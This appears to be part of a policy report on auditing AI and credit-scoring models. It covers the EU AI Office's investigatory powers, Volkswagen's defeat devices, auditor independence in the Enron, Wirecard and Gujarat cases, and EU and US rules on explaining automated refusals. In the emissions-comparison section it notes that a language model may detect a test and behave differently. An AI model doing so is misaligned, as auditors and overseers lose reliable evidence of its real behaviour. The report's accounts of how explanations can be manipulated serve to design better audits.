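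The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. It can require documents and other information under Article 91 of the AI Act, and evaluate a model under Article 92 if that information is insufficient. A provider that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

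The Commission sent its first requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some concerned safety, security and independent evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there were and what the companies had changed in response.

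The replies are still providers' statements about themselves, although the threat of a fine makes lying riskier. According to Uuk's summary, an open letter objects that the law's most demanding obligations rest on such statements and urges the EU to develop ways to verify them. The Commission is building secure test environments so it can examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

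The European Commission is also considering embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work with a provider's models, staff and documents for an extended period, much as employees do. Its *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on the subject in January 2027. The questions for discussion include whether evaluators should see training data, internal logs and unreleased models, and on what grounds a provider may delay publication of their findings.

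## What do emissions testing and financial auditing show about evidence supplied by the examined party?

An authority that requests a bank's files or queries the bank's model gets its evidence from the company it is examining. Car regulators and financial auditors have worked with such evidence for much longer, and some of their failures were very expensive.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

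Before a carmaker can sell a new model, most regulators measure its exhaust on a chassis dynamometer, a fixture that holds the car in place while its wheels turn. The car follows a published speed profile so that any laboratory can repeat the test. The US city test, for example, covers 17.8 kilometres in 31 minutes. Because the profile is published, the carmaker also knows exactly how the car will move during the test.

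*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) reconstructed how Volkswagen used this knowledge to detect tests. When the engine starts, the control software treats the drive as a test unless the temperature or air pressure is unusual. It then compares the distance the car has covered with pairs of curves that give the shortest and longest distance possible at each moment of a known test. A car driven at 120 kilometres per hour covers 20 kilometres in ten minutes, more than the whole US city test, so the software rules that test out. Once it has ruled out every test on its list, it switches to other engine settings.

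With these settings, the engine could recirculate less of its exhaust gas. Recirculation reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the car's soot filter. In a complaint cited by Contag and colleagues, New York's attorney general said the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use instead of the required 120,000. By weakening emissions controls only on the road, Volkswagen could pass the test and protect the filter. Some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

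The software didn't have to detect tests precisely. If it misclassified an ordinary trip as a test, the car merely ran cleanly for that trip.

### How road tests exposed the difference

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars in California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on motorways, in cities and in the hills. Car A emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and car B 5 to 20 times. Car C mostly met the limit but exceeded it about tenfold in the hills.

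In a California state laboratory, car A emitted about half the limit and car B just over a third. Car A's emissions were roughly 30 to 70 times as high on the road as in the laboratory. Cold engines can't explain the difference, because the road tests began with warm engines, which should pollute less. The routes alone don't explain it either, since car C stayed within the limit on most of them.

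The choice of road still mattered. Car B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, but it met the limit on flat stretches in cruise control at 120 kilometres per hour, so a team that tested it only under those conditions would have found nothing wrong.

Thompson and colleagues didn't name the manufacturers and confined their conclusions to the three cars. The university's article *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) identified the two worst as Volkswagens. According to Scientific American, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of cheating in September 2015, 16 months after the team's report, and Volkswagen admitted that 11 million of its cars contained the software. The road-testing project received only about $69,000 in funding, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

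### What the code added

The road tests showed that the cars behaved differently but not why. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searches engine software for code comparing a car's progress with known test profiles. It successfully analysed 924 versions of the software, averaging under two minutes each, and found such code in 406. In 333 of these, at least one profile was active.

Four versions of the software from December 2014 added a steering check for some profiles. If the driver turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second, the software treated the car as not being tested, because a car fixed in place for a test doesn't need steering. California was already investigating Volkswagen at the time.

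The search program would miss a cheat that works differently. Contag and colleagues found one by hand in the Fiat 500X, which cleaned its nitrogen-oxide catalyst less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as a standard test. Fiat Chrysler had publicly denied that its diesel cars could detect a test, which may have been literally true, because this cheat relied on a timer.

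### Europe's on-road tests

Before the Volkswagen scandal, a European Commission working group was already adding real-driving tests to the approval of new cars (ICCT, 2014). Afterward, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to the University of Michigan.

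The European Union made on-road tests compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. At first, the rules allowed a diesel car to emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. Traffic, weather and route vary from trip to trip, so a carmaker can no longer program a car to recognise the test by one exact speed profile. But the rules still define which trips count, and a car could behave differently on the others.

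Measuring excess emissions doesn't settle whether a carmaker broke the law. Many European manufacturers claimed that their cars qualified for exemptions, for instance when climbing a mountain. Automotive Testing Technology International reported that Fiat Chrysler objected to later West Virginia tests that a plaintiffs' law firm had apparently commissioned, and questioned whether road results were comparable with laboratory ones. Further tests can answer part of that objection. The ICCT white paper *Catching defeat devices* describes a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in a car's behaviour without reading its code.

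### Where the comparison with AI audits holds and fails

| | Diesel car | Model under audit |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a test | Published speed profile, no steering | Special interface for auditors, unusual queries |
| What the company changes | Engine settings | Individual answers or the whole model |
| Cost of mistaking a customer for an examiner | One clean trip | One fair decision |
| Independent check | Exhaust measured on the road | Decisions collected from real customers |
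| What reveals the mechanism | Engine software | Code, weights and internal documents |

A bank that answers auditors with a fairer model than the one it uses on customers is doing much the same as Volkswagen did in emissions tests, and probably with less effort if auditors have their own interface. A language model may also detect a test without being programmed to.

The comparison with emissions testing fails because a bank's decisions are harder to check independently than a car's exhaust. Exhaust is a physical output, and anyone with a car and the right instruments can measure it without asking the manufacturer. When a bank refuses an application, the only trace outside the bank may be the letter it sent the applicant. Testing one car is also enough to find that it exceeds a limit, but to find a gap in approval rates between two groups, an auditor needs hundreds of letters and has to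 know which group each applicant belongs to.

Volkswagen also couldn't take its software back, because it was already in millions of cars. Contag and colleagues got copies from the company's portal for repair shops and from car enthusiasts. But a bank's model stays on the bank's own servers, and if the bank replaces it overnight and deletes the old version, nobody can examine that version the way these researchers examined the engine software.

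The auditor of a model has one advantage over someone testing a car on the road, because the auditor can submit a real applicant's exact data again. No two drives are identical, so a carmaker can always blame different results on the hills or the traffic. But if the interface approves an applicant whom the bank refused, the bank has to explain the contradiction, perhaps by showing that it has since changed its model.

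### How financial auditors rank evidence

Financial auditors can't observe most of what they certify, so their standards rank evidence by reliability. Under both international and US standards, evidence the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence she gets through others, and evidence from a knowledgeable, independent outsider is more reliable than evidence from the company alone. The company's own records are more reliable if it has effective internal controls, and original documents are more reliable than copies.

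Suppose a company claims to have £10 million in cash. The auditor can count any notes in the safe herself, and she can ask the bank to confirm the account balance directly to her. A bank statement that the company gives her is weaker evidence, because the company could have altered it, and an entry in the company's own ledger is weaker still. This ranking usually holds, but an outside source may be mistaken or working with the company.

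By this ranking, a lender's explanation of its own decision ranks near the bottom, because the lender produces it, usually for the person it has to satisfy, and no outsider has a record to check it against. An auditor's own paired test ranks at the top, provided the results come from the model the lender actually uses.

### Enron and Wirecard

The ranking assumes that the auditor wants to know the truth. Enron, a US energy company, hid large debts in partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet, and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other services. Andersen would have risked losing both kinds of fees if it had challenged Enron's accounts, though this doesn't prove that it ignored problems for money.

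In response, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. It also created a board to inspect and punish audit firms, and had a committee of independent directors choose the auditor, though the audited company still pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) points out that three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt this.

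In June 2020, the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash in trust accounts probably did not exist. Two Philippine banks said that documents in their names were false and that Wirecard was not their client. In earlier years, Wirecard's auditor, EY, had reportedly relied on papers from a trustee and from Wirecard itself instead of asking a Singapore bank directly about cash the bank supposedly held.

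The papers appeared to come from outsiders, but the auditor received them through people she was supposed to be checking. Auditing standards already required auditors to control requests for outside evidence and have the replies sent straight to them. Germany's 2021 reform therefore dealt mainly with incentives and enforcement. It capped an auditor's time with the same listed company at ten years, increased auditors' liability and gave the financial regulator stronger powers to investigate.

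### The Gujarat trial

Neither scandal shows how much difference independence makes, because nobody can compare what happened at Enron with what would have happened under another auditor. Duflo and colleagues came close to such a comparison in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must commission a yearly environmental audit.

Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, whereas independent technicians who measured the same chimneys found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of their readings falsely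 showed compliance.

The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system with these rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

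False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent under the new system, from 29 to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the drop didn't happen because better auditors had joined the new system.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. A few extreme readings account for part of this drop, which shrinks to 0.11 if the researchers cap the top 1 percent of readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This may be because the regulator mostly penalized extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in over 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50 percent.

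Duflo and colleagues introduced the rules as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this rule had an effect of its own. The trial lasted only two years, and the technicians might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had run longer.

### Rules that carry over

The Gujarat results support having someone other than the provider choose and pay the auditor, with a fee that doesn't depend on the findings. The fee has to cover real testing, because a cheap audit may do little more than repeat the provider's own figures.

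A second examiner should also repeat a random share of the work without warning. If each report has a 20 percent chance of being checked again, a single false report will probably go unnoticed. But if an auditor files 15 false reports, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one of them is checked. For an AI audit, the provider would have to keep a copy of the audited model, or the second examiner couldn't tell whether a different result came from an error in the first audit or an update to the model.

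The Wirecard case shows that an auditor has to control how evidence reaches her. She should collect decision letters directly from applicants, not from a folder the bank has prepared. She also shouldn't rely on the bank for the figures she uses to interpret her evidence. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues have a rule that a platform must not supply the error rate for an auditor's matching method, and they compare this rule to the independence of financial auditors.

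The car tests also show that a published test needs to be paired with an unpredictable one, run under conditions of real use. The published test lets everyone compare results, and the unpredictable test shows whether those results hold when the company doesn't know it is being tested.

### Is punishment enough?

Auditing a company requires its own records, as a provider could point out, but heavy penalties for falsifying them may not be enough to keep it honest. Financial auditors need ledgers, and Contag and colleagues relied on technical documents by Bosch, which supplied the engine computers. Bosch had written these for engineers who needed to know how the software worked. Errors would have hindered its own customers, a safeguard that is missing when a company writes a document for an examiner.

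The second half has less support. General Motors paid an $11 million fine in the 1990s for Cadillacs that polluted more when the air conditioning was on, which it never was during tests. The fine didn't deter Volkswagen. Before the trial, Gujarat could strike off dishonest auditors and close plants that broke the rules, yet false reports were routine. The trial made the regulator more likely to learn the truth without increasing the penalties for polluting, and the plants with the most to fear from the existing penalties responded.

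Punishment can make company-supplied evidence useful, but only where someone independently checks enough of it. The checker needs a correct value to compare with the company's. The technicians in Gujarat could get one by putting their own probe into the same chimney. An examiner who recalculates a bank's SHAP values can catch false arithmetic, but if the bank chose the baseline that suited it, her numbers will match the bank's and there will be no false figure to punish.

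## What are European rights to an explanation worth if explanations can be manipulated?

A bank that explains a refusal with a convenient baseline hasn't stated a false figure, but it may still have broken the law if it was required to say more. Four European Union laws entitle people to explanations of decisions that software makes or supports. The value of these rights depends on what the bank has to state and whether anyone can check it.

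### What the laws require

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank, for example, may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law authorises them or the applicant explicitly consents. Where the bank relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can give her own view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

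Recital 71 adds that she should be able to obtain an explanation, but recitals are part of a law's preamble and only guide its interpretation. The binding text, in Articles 13 to 15, requires "meaningful information about the logic involved". Under Articles 13 and 14, the controller must provide this without being asked when it collects her data or gets it from someone else. Under Article 15, she can request it at any time, including after a refusal.

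| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | Does it apply on December 4, 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | The controller | People subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and consequences | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The controller | The same people | Human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest | Yes |
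| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer (the organisation using the system) | People who suffer significant harm from a decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | Probably, since August 2, 2026 |
| Consumer Credit Directive (2023), Article 18 | The lender | Consumers whose credit assessment involved automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and a human review | Yes, through national laws, since November 20, 2026 |
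| Platform Work Directive (2024), Article 11 | The labour platform | People who work through it | An explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, with written reasons for serious ones such as closing an account | Yes, where national law is in place (the deadline was December 2, 2026) |

The two directives take effect through national laws. If a country is late in passing its law, a worker there generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform.

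It is harder to say when Article 86 takes effect because the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and left unchanged the dates of duties it didn't specifically address. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, according to the online guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, so its original date should stand. But the rule classifying credit scoring as high-risk is in section 1 of Chapter III, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for systems classified under that rule. A bank could therefore argue that it doesn't yet use a "high-risk" system, and a court would have to decide.

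Even if Article 86 applies, the two duties that would make it useful are in sections that have been postponed. One requires deployers to tell people that they use a high-risk system, and the other requires developers to give deployers the information they need to interpret its output. An applicant who doesn't know that a bank used such a system is unlikely to ask about it.

Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already grant the same right. It will probably add little for consumers seeking loans, who already get explanation rights from the GDPR and the credit directive. It could matter more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects because of an AI ranking, since Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover the rejection when a human makes the final decision.

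Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed rewording it in 2025, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EU governments' first compromise draft appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). In late October, the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own (The Paypers, *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*), so the existing Article 22 remains the law for now.

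### When a credit agency's score is the decision

A lender that buys its scores from a credit agency may not know how the agency calculated them. The agency knows, but it can say that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the final authority on EU law, addressed this problem in SCHUFA Holding on December 7, 2023.

A lender refused someone a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights of the inputs as a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the duty to explain would fall only on the lender, which didn't have the information that the agency held.

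The ruling puts the duty on the party that controls the scoring model. It also makes it harder for a lender to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. But it didn't settle what the explanation must contain, so an Austrian court with a similar case kept its questions before the CJEU.

### An explanation that contradicted the decision

In that case, a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet then told her that her score was very good. It said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy entitled it to say no more.

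An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this wasn't enough for her to understand the score. "Equal weighting" resembles a feature attribution, since it gives each input a share but doesn't show what the shares add up to or what the score is compared with. The company supplied nothing further, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, considered the company's duty fulfilled. CK sued again.

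The second court appointed an expert, who said that CK needed the data about her that Dun & Bradstreet had used, the formula, the value it assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The expert added that the company should list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The court warned that if people couldn't verify explanations, companies could give false ones and the right would be useless. It asked the CJEU whether information counts as meaningful only if the recipient can tell that the decision was based on it.

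The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recognises "a genuine right to an explanation". However complex its model is, the company has to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used. The description has to be concise and intelligible, so the company cannot simply send her a complex formula or a detailed account of every step. If the score CK received differed from the one behind the refusal, the company also has to explain the difference.

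The CJEU answered the question about verification together with the questions about content, and its answer doesn't include a right to verify the explanation. CK can check that the company's data about her are correct, but that right comes from another part of Article 15. She is entitled to a true explanation, but she may not get the information she needs to check it.

A company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data from an applicant must give them to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much she may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret. The CJEU describes this step as a way to decide what the applicant may see, not as a test of the explanation. But an authority that has the formula and other customers' records can also check the explanation, and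 the expert's list of scores would be ideal for this.

### Would a SHAP chart or a counterfactual be enough?

The CJEU didn't discuss SHAP, but a SHAP chart alone would probably not be enough. When the bank from the first example compared the refused applicant with other recent arrivals, her income received −4 points, her debt −6 and her years at the address zero. If the chart left out inputs with a value of zero, she would not learn that the bank had used her time at the address, and if it included them, she might conclude that her time there didn't matter. The bank could solve the first problem by listing every input and the second by disclosing its reference dataset and explaining what the comparison means.

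Counterfactual explanations have better support. The CJEU said the Austrian court could accept a statement of the extent to which different personal data "would have led to a different result". This describes a counterfactual fairly closely, though the CJEU permits this kind of explanation without requiring it.

Hinns and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose loan model uses income, gender and years worked, and rejects Alice. When she asks for an explanation under the GDPR, he tells her that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but never mentions that the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and gets the loan.

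His counterfactual is true, and Alice's later success seems to confirm it. But under the 2025 judgment, he also has to let her understand which of her data the model used, and that includes her gender. If his letter leaves it out, he has probably broken the law without lying. Having to name the inputs therefore removes one of the most useful tricks of a provider that selects its counterfactuals. It doesn't help with proxies, since the lender that replaced a favoured district with its main branch could comply by listing "main branch".

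The list also doesn't show how much each input matters. The judgment refers to understanding which data the company used. The court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but it is unofficial. A national court could partly fix this by reading "variation in the personal data" to cover each input separately. The bank would then have to tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of €45,000, with no debt, or with eight years at her address. Having to give all three statements would leave the bank much less choice over what to disclose than selecting from a hundred possible counterfactuals. An input that changes the decision only in combination with others could still go unnoticed.

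### One refused application, from request to court

Suppose the same bank is in an EU country and its amounts are in euros. Its software gives the applicant 70 points, 30 fewer than she needs, and refuses her without any human involvement.

Under the Consumer Credit Directive, the bank must tell her promptly that it refused her, that it used automated processing, and how she can get a human assessment. She asks for an explanation and also makes a request under Article 15 of the GDPR. The bank normally has one month to answer that request and can take two more if it is complex.

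The bank wants to hide the role of the address, so it sends her a false formula with the address missing:

real score = 30 + 2 × income − 3 × debt + 5 × years at address

score in the letter = 40 + 2 × income − 3 × debt

The letter adds that she would have got the loan with an income of €45,000. The table shows each formula's result for her and for two other cases.

| Case | Income (€000) | Debt (€000) | Years at address | Real score | Score in the letter |
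|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 30 | 10 | 2 | 70 | 70 |
| The applicant with a higher income | 45 | 10 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Another customer | 30 | 10 | 8 | 100 | 70 |

Everything she can check from her own case is correct. The false formula gives her real score, and the advice about her income is sound. CK could tell something was wrong because a very good score didn't fit a refusal, but a careful bank won't report a score that conflicts with its decision.

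The copy of her personal data, which the bank must also give her under Article 15, might contain a clue. If the copy shows the date she moved in, she can ask why the bank keeps that date. If the bank replies that any further detail is a trade secret, it must now submit the allegedly secret information to the authority or a court.

She complains to the data protection authority, which costs her nothing. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, the authority can demand all the information it needs for its work. It asks for the formula and other customers' records and finds the customer with eight years at the address. The letter's formula would have refused him, but the bank gave him the loan, so his record proves the letter false. She can take the authority to court if it ignores her complaint for three months, and she can also sue the bank directly.

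A group of applicants could find the same contradiction without the authority by comparing their letters and decisions. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the EU governments' proposal would let a company reject access requests as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many similar requests solely to cause harm. That wording should not cover customers who each ask once to check whether the bank told the truth.

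Proving the letter false doesn't get the applicant her loan, because the real formula refuses her too. She gets a true explanation, compensation if she can show that the false one harmed her, and evidence for a claim that counting years at an address unlawfully disadvantages people who recently came to the country. To win that claim, she would need records of many applicants to show how counting those years affects the whole group.

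### What a false explanation costs the bank

Under Article 83 of the GDPR, authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties to inform people and give them access. They must consider whether the breach was intentional, so the bank with the invented formula should pay more than one that forgot to mention an input.

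Actual fines can be much smaller. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 after it failed to properly explain why automated decisions had rejected customers' credit card applications. If a bank faced a fine of that size and a 1 percent chance of being caught, its expected cost would be less than €5,000.

The guide mentioned earlier puts the maximum fine for violating Article 86 of the AI Act at €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. This seems to be a mistake, because Article 99(4) lists the duties to which that maximum applies, and Article 86 isn't among them. The penalty therefore depends on national law.

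Delay also weakens the threat, because few people would spend years litigating over a phone contract. More than five years passed between CK's victory in October 2019 and the CJEU's judgment in February 2025, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

### Can these explanations do what the law wants?

Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that manipulable explanations can't serve the law's purposes, which require a true explanation, because a provider whose interests conflict with the recipient's can choose among many defensible ones. They also quote the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who warned that a right to an explanation could create "a new kind of transparency fallacy", in which companies appear to comply while applicants gain nothing.

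Bordt and colleagues wrote that the GDPR contained no general right to an explanation and that the CJEU would have to settle how far the regulation's duties went. In its 2025 judgment, the court confirmed such a right for automated decisions. Its standard also avoids some of the ambiguity they describe. There may be no single true answer to which input mattered most, but a bank's statement about which inputs it used, or whether it used the formula in its letter, is either true or false, and a court can find it false.

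The ambiguity returns with complex models. "The procedure and principles actually applied" fit on one line for the bank's formula, but a company using a large neural network can't just send the weights. It has to summarise them, and it can choose the summary that suits it. Bordt and colleagues concluded that if the law demanded strong explanations for high-risk uses, companies would have to use simple, readable models. The CJEU hasn't gone that far, but it doesn't accept complexity as an excuse, which gives companies a reason to prefer such models.

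In a passage that Bordt and colleagues quote, Mireille Hildebrandt argues instead that data protection law requires a justification of the decision rather than an account of how the software reached it. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban similarly want people to be able to challenge a decision's "normative grounds". On this view, the bank has to defend counting years at an address, perhaps by claiming that people who move less often repay more reliably. An authority could test that claim with repayment records. Whether the bank should count the address is a better question than how many points SHAP assigns to it, but it arises only once the applicant knows that the address counted. A bank can also justify a rule that it doesn't use, as it could have done in the false letter with income and debt.

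Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell defend counterfactuals as a way to understand, contest and alter decisions. The CJEU treats contesting the decision as the main purpose of the right, and an explanation can serve that purpose without describing the whole model. If the bank's letter says that the applicant owes €10,000 and she really owes €1,000, she can correct the figure and ask for a new decision. Manipulated attributions don't prevent this, as long as the letter states the data the bank used. The defence is weaker when the data are right but the rule is unfair, because she then depends on the bank to reveal the rule.

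Rawal and colleagues, who include the same three authors, now say that their Rule of Thumb method meets specific requirements of leading AI regulations. The method looks for the features that best predict a system's decisions. An authority could use it to check a bank's letter against past decisions. It fits the 2025 judgment less well as the bank's own explanation, because the CJEU requires the bank to explain the procedure it "actually applied", and the bank may not have used those features.

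A third defence is that the bank is liable for what its explanation says. Even if the applicant can't check the letter, the bank has put its claims in writing, and an authority, a court or a former employee may later show that they were false. This is the most convincing defence in an adversarial context because it doesn't assume that the bank is honest. But it works only for statements precise enough to be proved false. "Income was the most important factor" commits the bank to almost nothing, because it can always name a method by which this is true. The bank could be fined for writing "We used only your income and debt" if a single record showed otherwise.

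Authorities could therefore demand a complete list of inputs, a counterfactual for each input and the version of the model that made the decision. This would fit with Hinns and colleagues' recommendation that explanations be reproducible and standardised, because cherry-picking is hard to detect afterwards. The authority would also need the bank to keep that version of the model. Article 5(2) of the GDPR already gives the bank a reason to do so. It requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they handled personal data lawfully and transparently, and a bank that has deleted the model will find it hard to show that its letter was true.

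## How do United States credit and hiring rules treat reasons and audits supplied by companies?

A lender in the United States must tell a refused applicant its main reasons but, unlike a European bank, doesn't have to explain the logic of its model. In hiring, New York City instead requires a published statistic about how a tool treats whole groups of applicants.

### Choosing the reasons for a refusal

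The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. A lender has 30 days to answer a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the applicant the specific principal reasons. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough under the text quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*.

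The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's reasons to accurately describe factors it actually scored and to include every principal one. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. It doesn't have to give a fixed number of reasons either, and the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

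The lender can also choose how to identify the principal reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. Both select the inputs on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average, which can be taken over either all applicants or those who only just passed. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either method.

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples is in the United States and its amounts are in dollars. It gives every applicant 30 points, adds or subtracts the points in the table, and lends to applicants who score at least 100. The applicant scores 70.

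| Input | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 80 | 20 | 72 | 12 |
| Debt | −30 | −24 | 6 | −15 | 15 |
| Years at address | 10 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 5 |

If the bank gives two reasons, the first comparison produces "income" and "length of residence", and the second produces "debt" and "income". For a linear model like this one, the shortfalls in both comparisons are SHAP values, each computed with a different reference dataset. A bank that prefers not to discuss its rule about addresses can use the second comparison and truthfully say that it followed the commentary.

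The rule does exclude some choices. The lender that favours one district probably couldn't compare an applicant only with her neighbours, because the district is the top reason when she is compared with all applicants. It is also the top reason when she is compared with those who barely passed, unless few of them live in the favoured district.

### How well explanation tools work for an honest lender

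The strongest evidence that software can find such reasons comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by the non-profit research organisation FinRegLab and two Stanford business professors. The researchers built four credit models from a credit bureau's records of US consumers for 2009 to 2017. They selected 3,000 applicants whom one of the models would have refused because it estimated their risk of default at above 10 percent. Tools from five companies and four open-source tools then identified the four inputs that counted most against each applicant.

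Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values for the four inputs. If the model approved that person, something else must have contributed to the refusal. In the second, they improved the four inputs and checked whether the model then approved the applicant. The table gives the average results for the complex models.

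| How the tool chose the four inputs | Similar applicants approved | Refused applicants approved after the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in predicted risk | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

The SHAP tools clearly did better than chance, but LIME barely did. LIME was more useful on a simple logistic regression, where 18 percent of similar applicants were approved, compared with 27 percent for random inputs. So a lender can get informative reasons from a complex model if it chooses its tool well.

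But several tools can pass these tests and still give different reasons. For the complex models, two of the successful SHAP tools shared an average of only 1.8 of their four inputs. Blattner and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to overlapping inputs, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. When they grouped inputs by the kind of information they contained, the average rose to 2.25 out of four. A lender could therefore still choose between good tools based on the reasons they produced, and could even choose between runs of the same tool, as Hwang and colleagues found in 2026.

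Accurate reasons also don't tell most applicants how to get a loan. When the researchers improved the four inputs named by the best kind of tool, the models still refused 87 percent of the applicants. Some applicants were far from the threshold, and the complex models used hundreds of inputs, so improving four could rarely change the outcome.

The researchers assumed the lender was honest. They built the main models, companies that volunteered for the study supplied the others, and nobody was trying to hide an input. The study didn't test a lender that picks its tool after seeing the reasons, or one that trains its model to make the tool give misleading reasons, as Slack and colleagues did. It also left out the last step, in which the lender turns inputs into the phrases in its letter, because the credit bureau had masked some of the inputs' names. The funders included JPMorgan Chase, a lender.

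An examiner could still use the first test against a dishonest lender by searching its records for an approved applicant who matches the refused applicant on every reason in the letter. In the European example, one such record proved the bank's letter false.

### What remains of the federal rules

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB reminded lenders that they must check the accuracy of methods that approximate a complex model. Blattner and colleagues note that the circular didn't specify how. The circular is only guidance, but Regulation B and its commentary already require lenders to give accurate reasons. The CFPB overhauled the regulation in 2026, and none of the three main changes concerns the reasons for a refusal.

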